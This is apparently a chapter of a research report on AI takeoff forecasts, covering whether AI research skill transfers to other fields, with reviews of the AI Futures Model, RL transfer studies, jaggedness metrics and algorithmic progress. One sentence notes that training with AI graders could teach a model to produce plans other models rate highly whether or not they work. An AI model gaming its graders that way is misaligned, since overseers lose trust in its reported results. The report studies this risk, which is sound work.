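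The model bases its scale of taste on human researchers. The best researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment, a gap called one "median-to-top jump". The model extends this scale beyond the human range, multiplying taste by about 3.7 at each jump until its upper limits start to apply. A superintelligent AI researcher is two jumps above the best human and so has roughly 50 times the taste of the median researcher. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would really have ideas 50 times better.

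The model links AI research ability to all other abilities through one parameter, the number of median-to-top jumps in research taste that a system needs beyond a superhuman AI researcher to reach TED-AI. It doesn't track medicine, diplomacy or hacking. Once a system's research taste has risen by the required number of jumps, the model counts it as matching top experts in all of these fields, and superintelligence requires further jumps on the same scale. Because taste in standard deviations rises with the logarithm of effective compute, each jump requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. If that factor were 100, a number chosen only for illustration, setting the parameter to one would place top-expert ability in every field at 100 times the superhuman researcher's effective compute, and setting it to three would place it at a million times.

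This value seems to be mostly a guess. The AI Futures Project says that some of its parameter values rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". It based the growth of research taste on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various tests, but it describes the translation from AI R&D ability to general ability as "very rough". In the model's sensitivity analysis, an unfavourable value for this parameter could by itself stretch the time from automated coder to superintelligence from about five years in the median simulation to more than six and a half. The rate at which research taste improves has a larger effect.

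The definition of TED-AI makes the parameter harder to interpret. The system must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs, though it needs only enough computation to do a tenth of them at once. It gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A system with little skill at sales on the first day could therefore still qualify if the company spent those months collecting records of sales calls and training the system on them. The parameter combines skill transfer with the redirected research that fits into the preparation time, so testing only one of them could not establish its value. The parameter also leaves out physical work, since the jobs are remote.

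*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) shows how the takeoff model turns a measurement of AI research into a forecast about all tasks. It tested the experimental side of research taste on eight AI research problems. The AI being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. The best AI, Opus 5.5, reached the best human expert's score on a fixed problem with 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

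Jaffe and Sherburn then put their estimate into the AI Futures Model. The probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The starting figure was already well above the December 2025 figure of 38%. They call the substitution naive because their tasks have quick feedback and easily checked results. When they scored models on their final results and ignored the computation used, they found no acceleration.

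The new information was only about designing machine learning experiments, but it changed the forecast date for AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody had measured any change in AI's ability to run a business or plan a campaign. If the estimated number of jumps to top-expert ability is too low, the forecast date should be later, but faster growth in research taste would still bring it forward.

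Lifland has pointed out that the model also implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, when data might be more or less of a bottleneck. He guessed that modelling data explicitly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where AI-generated data is hard to rely on. This was one reason his own forecast was about a year and a half later than the model's. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, thinks the model is the best existing one of the intelligence explosion, but says he trusts it less on takeoff speeds than on when automation arrives.

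### The two reasons behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project had needed the same step for AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within about a year. In a supplement on takeoff, the project explicitly assumed that once an AI was extremely good at AI R&D, many of its skills would transfer, so it would not need to be much more capable to handle every other domain, especially if it had trained in environments designed to teach general skills.

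A reader replied in an online discussion that the step seemed under-argued for something so important to the conclusion, and that other arguments for an imminent intelligence explosion had the same gap. An AI 2027 co-author agreed that the supplement had not justified the step thoroughly and said they hadn't got around to it. He gave two basic reasons for believing it.

- Becoming fully superhuman at work that requires pursuing long-term goals across a diverse range of situations seems to require agency skills that would transfer pretty well to other domains.
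- Once AI systems have superhuman data efficiency, they can very quickly pick up whatever knowledge a new domain requires.

According to the argument from agency, skills learned in AI research transfer to other work. AI research involves planning over weeks, recovering from failed experiments and deciding when to give up, and a lawyer or a general needs to do similar things. But the argument depends on how varied AI research is. Most of it takes place inside a computer, where a system can undo a mistake and run the experiment again, and no one is trying to deceive it. Experiments on models trained for research can test how well these skills transfer.

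The argument from data efficiency could hold even if no skills transferred, because a system that learned quickly enough could learn new tasks from scratch. But it assumes that the research loop will produce such a system. In his comments on the 2025 model, Kokotajlo named data efficiency and continual learning on the job as two limitations of current AI that seemed especially plausible to him. He said he would not be that surprised if recent progress had covered only a small part of the distance to human level. He also thought it quite plausible that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate almost all AI R&D without solving either problem, by learning from the experience of many deployed copies at once.

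If he is right, the research loop might close before AI systems learn efficiently, and the automated researchers would have to invent efficient learning afterwards. Kokotajlo expects such breakthroughs soon after research accelerates. That is a reasonable hope for very fast researchers, but the second reason then depends on a prediction about what they will discover. Even a very efficient learner needs some data, which can be scarce in fields outside software.

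### An illustration with two inputs

A small formula invented for this report, which none of these modellers uses, shows how much depends on the missing data. Let

H = E^a × D^(1−a)

H is ability in some field, E is software efficiency, and D is the data and feedback available in that field. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much ability depends on software. The table shows how much H increases if the research loop raises E 1,000-fold while D either doubles or rises tenfold. The last row uses a different formula, in which whichever input has grown less limits the growth of H.

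| Importance of software | H if data doubles | H if data rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| a = 0.5 | about 45-fold | 100-fold |
| a = 0.1 | about 3.7-fold | about 16-fold |
| Scarcer input sets the limit | 2-fold | 10-fold |

A 1,000-fold improvement in software thus produces anything from a doubling to a 1,000-fold gain, depending on the field. Models that put every task on one scale of effective compute in effect assume that a is 1. The AI Futures Model gets the same result in a different way. If data grows in proportion to algorithms, D rises 1,000-fold along with E, and H rises 1,000-fold whatever the value of a.

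Superhuman data efficiency fits most easily into the last row. If systems learned 100 times as much from each example, doubling the data would count as a 200-fold increase, and H would rise 200-fold. Redirected research instead raises D itself. This makes no difference where a is 1 but a large difference where data is the limiting factor, so an automated researcher that can collect or simulate good data could matter more to a field than one that finds a better optimiser.

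The formula can't support a forecast. Nobody has measured *a* for persuasion, strategy or robotics, and the units of *H* are arbitrary, since a doubling of persuasive ability has no agreed meaning. The inputs also overlap, because better software can produce useful simulations and artificial examples.

### If broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject the order of events that most of these models assume. In a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, they argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the whole economy, and relatively little from automating R&D. They attributed only a modest part of past productivity growth to R&D, and much of the rest to things like investment in more and better equipment. They also argued that research jobs involve much besides abstract reasoning, including handling equipment and coordinating with other people,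 so AI that could do a whole research job would already have the abilities needed for most other jobs.

If this holds for AI research, the step from AI R&D to everything else largely disappears, because AI gains the other abilities before it fully automates AI research. Bostrom suspects that real technology research needs many kinds of skill, which supports the same conclusion. But AI research is unusually well suited to early automation, because its experiments run on computers and their results are often easy to score. Claude already does a far larger share of Anthropic's AI R&D than AI does of work across the economy. Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger for drug development than for work on language models, and within AI research it is strongest for the planning and management that people still mostly do.

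In a July 2026 report on its *The future of AI* page, Epoch AI also argues that even after AI automates R&D, limits on how much research can proceed in parallel could delay a technological singularity. This objection concerns the pace of the loop and would apply equally if skills transferred perfectly.

The size of the economic effect is a weaker guide to danger. In the growth model behind his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson found that unlimited cognitive labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed, because thinking cannot replace the materials and machines needed to build a house. A cyber attack needs far fewer materials and machines. Davidson warned that economic signs of AI progress may appear only long after developers have built systems with dangerous abilities.

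## Whether a model trained for AI research is good at other work

AI 2027 predicts that an AI that can pursue long-term goals in research will pursue them well in other fields too. Nobody can test this directly yet, because no AI carries out AI research from start to finish without people. Researchers can run a smaller version of the test by training a model on one kind of task, such as mathematics or coding, and measuring how its scores change on tasks that the training left out. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and got conflicting results, partly because they started from very different models.

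### How practice at one task could improve another

In reinforcement learning, a model often takes many steps before it receives a score. To repair a program, for example, it might read the error report, guess at the cause, edit a file, run the tests, see a failure and edit again. If the program then works, training makes the whole sequence more likely, including the habit of running a test before declaring the job finished. The parameters that store this habit also produce the model's answers about contracts and travel plans, so it may start checking those too. Planning, persistence after a failure and sensible use of tools could spread in the same way.

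Such habits help only if the model already has most of the knowledge the new task requires. For example, rechecking a diagnosis won't correct it if the model has never learned about the disease.

Training a model on one task can also make it worse at others. The parameter changes that help with the first task may harm performance on the rest, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or a model may learn a shortcut that works only where it trained. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that trained in BabyAI, a simulated world that lists the available actions at every step. They came to depend on the list, and their long-term reasoning declined. Developers can try to prevent this by standardising how agents call tools, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), so that skills learned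 on mathematics are more likely to carry over to other subjects.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

One of the more encouraging results comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model from Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download, using only mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, and the other with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table shows the percentage scores.

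| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognising made-up answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

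Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other ability in the table, though some only slightly. Imitation badly damaged several of them. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less than imitation did, which may be why the model forgot less.

Some of the large gain in planning probably has little to do with mathematics. The researchers started from a raw pre-trained model, which had not yet learned to answer questions in the expected way. Both kinds of training raised its planning score by more than 50 points, so much of the gain may come from learning to work through a question and state an answer.

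*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 18 models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects covered by the training and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. Results varied so much between models that these averages are a poor guide to any one of them. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in both.

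Because the developers had used different data and methods, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, coding or knowledge-based reasoning. Mathematics practice improved coding, but both mathematics and coding practice lowered performance on a group of tests covering law, finance and medicine. They concluded that gains spread between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning. However, when they repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so the training does not always harm performance in other subjects.

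The starting models may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Hu's small model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, so it had probably already made the easy general gains that were still available to Huan's raw model. In this respect, Hu's model is more like one that a leading company would train further. But it is also far smaller, and a small model may be less able to learn a new skill without disturbing others.

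In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects, then tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when they had trained on a different subject. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code will output without running it) only when they trained on those subjects directly. Training on coding therefore did little for simulation, though the two skills are closely related.

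The researchers' explanation is that pre-training text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on almost anything can bring out abilities the model already partly has, while it has to learn less familiar skills. This fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. The study may slightly overstate transfer, because the researchers chose the version of each model with the best average score across the tests.

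They also found that removing problems that were too easy or too noisy improved a model in its own subject but reduced transfer to other subjects. A company that selects its training tasks to produce the best possible AI researcher could therefore improve the model's other abilities less than it would with a less selective set.

Other experiments found large gains in mathematics from training on puzzles and games. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the models did poorly at the games. The games taught no algebra, so such gains are easier to explain if practice mainly improves general habits of reasoning.

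### Training on long tasks

Exam questions are a poor proxy for AI research, in which a system has to take many steps and react to what happens. Skills at such multi-step tasks have transferred less reliably in small models. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text-based simulations (an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and a box-pushing puzzle) and tested it in the others. Its success rate rose by 20 to 61 percentage points in the simulation where it practised, but its scores in the others mostly fell. After practice in the shop, for example, its success rate on household tasks dropped from 25.8% to 10.8%.

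Training on the puzzle damaged other skills less than training on the household simulation, although the household was far more realistic. Liu and colleagues found that two properties of an environment mattered more than realism: how much information the agent had to read and how long a plan it had to make. To test the role of information, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw. The model trained in the shop then succeeded at 17.8% of household tasks, up from 10.8% without the added text but still below its success rate before it had practised shopping.

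AI research has both properties to a high degree, since it involves long records of experiments and plans that take days or weeks. This is a reason to expect more transfer from it than from shopping. But the researchers compared only four environments and called their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* found mostly positive transfer between unseen environments, though the results depended heavily on the test environment. Breadth of training may also matter. In *Gym-V* (2026), which uses image-based tasks, training on a broad set of tasks improved performance on other tasks, while narrow training reduced it. Training on one multi-turn game rarely helped with another and sometimes made the model worse at it. A leading company can train on thousands of varied coding and research tasks, so its training is likely to be closer to the broad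 case.

Much larger models have given better results. Surge AI, a company that makes training data, tested transfer from office work to software, the opposite direction from the AI research loop. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. Although the training included no software engineering tasks, the model's success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on fixing problems in real software projects.

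The researchers found that after training, the model ran formal tests on its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and spent less of its effort rereading things it had already seen. In an office task, the original model had to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a shop. It divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, flagged the result as strange and continued. The trained model correctly divided visits by clicks. A habit of checking results should catch this sort of error in any field.

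The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence that long tasks teach general skills. It was one training run on one model. Before the reinforcement learning, the model studied 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by a different model, Kimi K2.6, and might have picked up that model's working habits. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same run, lists terminal use among the office skills. Programmers also use terminals constantly, so the office and software work overlapped more than their names suggest. The reward also gave a little credit for using tools even when the result was poor, so the model may partly have learned to try harder. Its score rose by 2.8 points on a test of command-line work and by 5.3 points on simulated customer service.

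In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, a later experiment limited to coding, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. Its scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 points. The largest gain was on a test of building complete software systems over several hours, where the model went from solving 1 task out of 20 to solving 5, although none of its training tasks were that long.

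The reward explains some of what the model learned. The model received partial credit for each requirement it met, but no credit if it broke a feature that had worked before. In the cases the researchers examined, the original model had often dropped a requirement or tested only what its own code already did. After training, it met the whole specification and devised its own checks. Mehta and colleagues concluded that it had learned a way of finishing work, since it already had most of the relevant knowledge. This gives some reason to expect the skill to transfer, because lawyers and laboratory scientists also need to finish their work. But the experiment didn't test the model on law or laboratory science, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that small collections of expert-made tasks are useful.

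### Hacking

If gains spread most easily between similar kinds of work, hacking should be among the first abilities to improve with coding practice, since both depend on understanding how programs behave. A model can also learn much about software security in pre-training, because people have written a great deal about it.

Two of the benchmarks in the later Surge AI experiment include security tasks alongside software engineering and scientific computing. The model's score on one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.1, rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. That score combines several kinds of work, so the increase doesn't show that the model got better at security. It does make an improvement more plausible, because being better at command-line work is useful to an attacker.

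A company's own model, such as OpenAI's Astra, is harder to draw conclusions from, because its developers may also have trained it on security tasks. Security tasks suit reinforcement learning, since a program can check whether an attempt succeeded in a test environment. A model could also get some security practice without its developers intending it, because ordinary collections of software repairs include some security repairs.

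The Surge AI experiments suggest a cleaner test. Developers could train one copy of a model on coding tasks with everything related to security removed, train a second copy directly on security, and compare how much each improves at hacking. If the first copy gained nearly as much as the second, most of the improvement would be spillover.

The answer would affect what a company could do about the risk. If hacking ability comes mainly from practice on security tasks, a company can leave those tasks out of training. If it comes with better coding, a company can't build an excellent automated programmer without also building a capable hacker, and would have to rely on controlling who uses the model and which requests it refuses.

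Some parts of hacking are further from programming. Defended networks have staff and software watching for intruders, and coding practice offers little experience of an opponent who changes tactics. This gap might be less of an obstacle for attackers because they can often keep trying after they fail. A bank could not use an AI customer service system that succeeded only one time in 20, but an attacker whose AI had the same success rate would have about a 92% chance of at least one success across 50 independent targets. The real chance could be lower, since a failed attempt might alert other targets.

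### Uneven abilities across jobs

Companies' finished models are another kind of evidence, though they don't come from controlled experiments. If training for research improved everything at a similar rate, these models' strengths and weaknesses should gradually even out.

The broadest comparison, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI work on these tasks. The paper found that AI improves mostly in "rising tides", with steady progress across many tasks at once, rather than in "crashing waves", with sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Models succeeded about 60% of the time at tasks that take a person around an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and more than 70% of the time by the third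 quarter of 2025. The paper projects that, if the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

METR found that within a few years, models went from almost never succeeding at some tasks to almost always succeeding. Its measurements of task length concern software, where AI companies have concentrated much of their training, so such rapid gains may not be typical of other work.

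Similar gains across professions could come from skill transfer, or from more computation and practice in every profession. The sample also leaves out physical work and any task that language models could not address at all, so the gains look more even than they would across whole jobs.

AI does much worse on longer projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), a notice about the study, reports that AI was still failing at 95% or more of remote freelance projects in April 2026. Both results can be true because a project contains many tasks. If a project had ten parts, and a model succeeded at each with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, it would complete the whole project only about 3% of the time. Real parts are not independent, since a good agent can notice and repair its mistakes, so the checking and persistence learned from long coding tasks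 could matter a great deal in other jobs. A modest improvement in reliability on each part would improve results on whole projects much more.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to measure jaggedness itself. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first compare a model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

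A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average person, or above the average expert if experts are the comparison group. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these z values across all tasks. A model that is two standard deviations above average at every task has a J of 0, as does one that is two below at every task.

Morris and colleagues calculated J for two older Google models on two tests, purely to illustrate the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z of 1.99 in competition mathematics and −1.02 in visual puzzles, so its J was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had 2.29 and 0.47, so its J was 0.91. The newer model was less jagged because its visual reasoning had improved much more than its mathematics, but two tests are too few to establish a trend. They also suggested that reinforcement learning on particular goals may make models more jagged.

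The index can hide a growing gap between AI research and other abilities, which is a drawback for studying the AI research loop. This happens because the example caps z at 3 to stop extreme values from dominating. Suppose a model is 10 standard deviations above human experts at AI research and level with them at negotiation. Its J is 1.5. If a later model is 30 above at research and 2 above at negotiation, J falls to 0.5, suggesting a smoother profile, although the gap between the two abilities has grown from 10 to 28. The uncapped scores for each task would be more useful for detecting this, at least on tests where human performance gives a meaningful scale.

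### Whether the unevenness will last

In a talk published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives several reasons to expect AI abilities to stay uneven. Success in coding and mathematics is easy to check, which makes reinforcement learning effective, but nobody can quickly score a business strategy whose results may take years to appear. Some tasks also depend on information that is hard to put into a form a model can read. A programmer's files are already text, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to know which official documents are out of date, which of several awkward computer systems to use and whom to ask for an exception.

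Other differences come from the setting. A scientist using AI for research wants it to succeed, whereas a military opponent wants it to make mistakes. Physical work is harder still, and Toner points out that even work that people could do remotely may depend on physical experience. She describes a senior scientist who could advise on an experiment over a video call because he had spent decades working with equipment himself.

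Toner accepts that AI may eventually exceed people at most or all things. Her argument is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. That could matter most to someone trying to prevent a disaster, because a country might face highly capable AI hackers several years before it had AI that could manage its hospitals during an attack.

She also sets out the opposing view that automated AI R&D would remove the unevenness, because the AI could do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses. There is a good case for this view, because research could target a weakness such as grant administration directly instead of relying on coding practice to improve it. Other AI models could grade work that has no simple right answer, and better tools could bring scattered documents together. Visual puzzles were once a standard example of a weakness of language models, yet the puzzle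 score used for Gemini's z values rose from 41% to 75% in a single generation.

An AI could surpass people at everything while its abilities stayed as uneven as they are today, if they all improved until even the weakest was above the human level. Whether this happens depends more on how fast the weakest abilities improve than on how far they lag behind the strongest.

The case for redirected research does not support the claim that training for research automatically produces a good negotiator. It also assumes that automated researchers can get useful data and judge success in the weak areas, two things Toner expects to be difficult. Training with AI graders, for instance, could teach a model to write plans that other AI models rate highly, whether or not the plans would work.

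The current pattern of strengths and weaknesses cannot settle the disagreement, because AI companies decide which skills to train. Suppose two models are excellent at coding and poor at planning events, but one company tried for years to teach its model event planning and the other never tried. The second model might become good at it after a few months of work. Strong results are ambiguous too, since a high score in law may come from practice tasks that the company paid lawyers to write.

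The controlled experiments avoid this problem, but they measured only what additional practice changed in models already trained on an enormous amount of general text. Most used a few thousand tasks or fewer and models that were not at the frontier. Their results support some transfer of working habits, particularly to related tasks. They give much less reason to expect that practice at AI research would give a model knowledge it lacked.

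## Whether methods and efficiency gains carry from one field to another

A training method can carry over to a new field even if no single model is good at both the old and new work, but someone has to supply the new field's data and train another system on it. How much work that takes depends on which part of the training recipe is being reused. An optimiser adjusts numbers the same way whatever they represent, but a collection of marked tax returns is mainly useful for learning about tax.

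Nearly all the evidence comes from methods that people found, since AI systems have only recently begun to discover improvements of their own.

### One algorithm, three games

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, an extension of the program that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its training cycle contains nothing specific to Go. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these to explore promising continuations and choose a move. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the moves the search favoured and its estimates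 move towards the actual result.

To build AlphaZero, the researchers had to remove some features of AlphaGo Zero that depended on Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how good the position is, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training positions from every one it played. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero didn't use this method. It also had to allow for draws. The researchers used the same architecture and settings for all three games, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves in each. They still had to supply each game's rules and a way of representing its board and moves as numbers.

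AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. Stockfish and Elmo contained decades of refinements specific to their games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

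The method carried over to chess, but the trained Go network did not. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters and using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games, so the chess network took as much computation as it would have if nobody had trained a program on Go. A company that found a better learning algorithm would also have to do the full training computation in each field where it wanted to use it, unless it could train one model on several fields together.

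Methods also carry over to board games unusually easily. Unlike a hostage negotiation, a board game has complete rules, so the researchers could start on shogi as soon as they had written its rules down. A computer can also play millions of games without harming anyone, and the final position gives an exact score.

### From words to images

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, began in 2017 as a translation system. It splits its input into tokens, usually short pieces of text, and uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw on information from others. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into small square patches and fed them to a transformer as tokens. They changed only how the tokens were made, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023).

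How well this worked depended on the amount of data. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures, the transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size, which were the standard at the time. Convolutional networks have a useful built-in assumption that a pattern such as an edge means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture, while a transformer has to learn this from examples. When the researchers trained the transformer on much larger collections first, it matched or beat the best existing systems and needed substantially less computation to train.

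An architecture that assumes little about its input suits many fields, but it needs more data to make up for the missing assumptions. Transferring such an architecture therefore helps most in fields that already have plenty of data. In a field with only a few thousand useful examples, a specialised design might do better for years.

Transformers have since spread much further. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, relies heavily on attention, and so do many models that control robot arms using camera images and written instructions. But adapting a method to a new field can require a lot of additional work. AlphaFold 2's designers added components that track the relationship between each pair of amino acids, and they trained it on protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out in laboratories.

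Once two fields share an architecture, later improvements can pass between them with much less effort. Image researchers could immediately use many of the optimisations that language researchers had developed. For instance, a faster way to compute attention on a chip works the same whether the tokens represent words or patches of an image. The transformer took three years to get from translation to a strong result on images, but improvements to it no longer have to be redesigned for images.

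### Most proposed improvements fail even in their own field

Successful transfers are easier to remember than the many ideas that failed. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to correct for this by testing dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase with the same settings. Their models had roughly 220 million parameters and predicted missing text, answered questions, summarised articles and translated English into German.

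Narang and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas first developed in the codebase used for the tests. That last group suggests that some published gains depended on details of the software. Narang and colleagues also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check their versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

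These results are weaker evidence about transfer between fields than the paper's title suggests. The changes that helped usually did so across all the kinds of training and testing, while most of the others didn't help outside the experiments that introduced them. All the tasks also involved text. The main lesson is that many published improvements aren't real, and that the real ones carry over fairly well between similar tasks.

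That was five years ago, with small models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to a modern model with 1.2 billion parameters. They gave every version the same data and nearly the same computation, and trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much scores varied by chance. Only two changes produced improvements that survived a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The better one, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other made training collapse in all three attempts when the researchers scaled the model up to 3 billion parameters. Five changes made the model significantly worse.

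Two of these changes came from work on images, so they are a small test of transfer between fields. LayerScale, designed for image-recognition transformers, lowered the language model's score by 0.9 points. Sandwich normalisation, from an image generator, raised it by 0.5 points at the smaller size and about 1 point at the larger, though the first gain didn't pass the strict test and the second rests on single training runs. Two examples are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a technique that works well on images can make a language model worse.

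The prospects for transfer are better over the long run because the field keeps the few ideas that work. Zhao and colleagues' baseline model already included a newer activation function and a simpler form of normalisation, both of which Narang and colleagues had found helpful in 2021. An automated laboratory could tolerate a high failure rate if its tests were cheap and reliable.

Tests that take little compute are often unreliable, though. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a model's usual attention formula with sigmoid attention, its error in predicting text rose by only 2.4%, but its average test score fell by 16 points. An automated researcher that measured only prediction error would have rated the change nearly harmless. This risk is greater when someone applies a change in a field with few good tests.

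### Optimisers, scaling rules and harnesses

Optimisers probably carry over between fields more easily than any other part of the training recipe, because they work only with gradients, which show how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Adam, introduced in 2014, became a common choice for language, images and robot control. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the choice of optimiser reduced the computation needed to train small language models by less than a factor of two. An optimiser's settings carry over less well than the algorithm itself. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly scale up a transformer with SGD, an older optimiser, once they used large batches of data, whereas another group had found only a small gap between SGD and Adam with the right settings.

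A scaling rule tells developers how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that put more of any budget increase into model size than into data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow at the same rate, which is now called the Chinchilla rule after their model. The OpenAI rule was based partly on models too small to show the right pattern, so it failed when developers applied it to larger models in the same field.

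The numbers in such rules vary even between collections of text. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, each doubling of computation removed about 6% of the avoidable prediction error. The figure from DeepMind's work, which used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, is about 10%. A developer of robots or medical models should not expect either number to hold, but the procedure of training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their errors and using the curve to plan a large one does carry over.

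Harnesses should spread quickly because nobody has to retrain a model to use one. The general parts of a harness, such as its memory, could help with almost any work done on a computer, but the parts built for one field would not carry over. A harness for programmers might include a compiler and a set of tests, while one for handling insurance claims needs access to customers' records and instructions on which payments a person must approve. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements made after training, such as better prompts or harnesses, often helped as much as multiplying the training computation by more than five, and occasionally by about a hundred. Those gains were in particular domains, and the average across domains would presumably be lower.

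### What algorithmic progress is made of

A figure such as "training efficiency doubles every eight months" doesn't show which parts of the training recipe improved. Other fields could share the gains if they came mostly from portable parts, but would get much less if they came mostly from better data for particular tasks.

Epoch AI researchers estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this by training small models with and without well-known innovations. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the necessary computation 7.9-fold. These included the switch to transformers from the older LSTM networks, which read text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the innovations must overlap.

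They then found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy standard of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended the trend to the amount of computation developers used in 2023 and got the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| OpenAI's scaling rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
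| Changes whose benefit does not grow with scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

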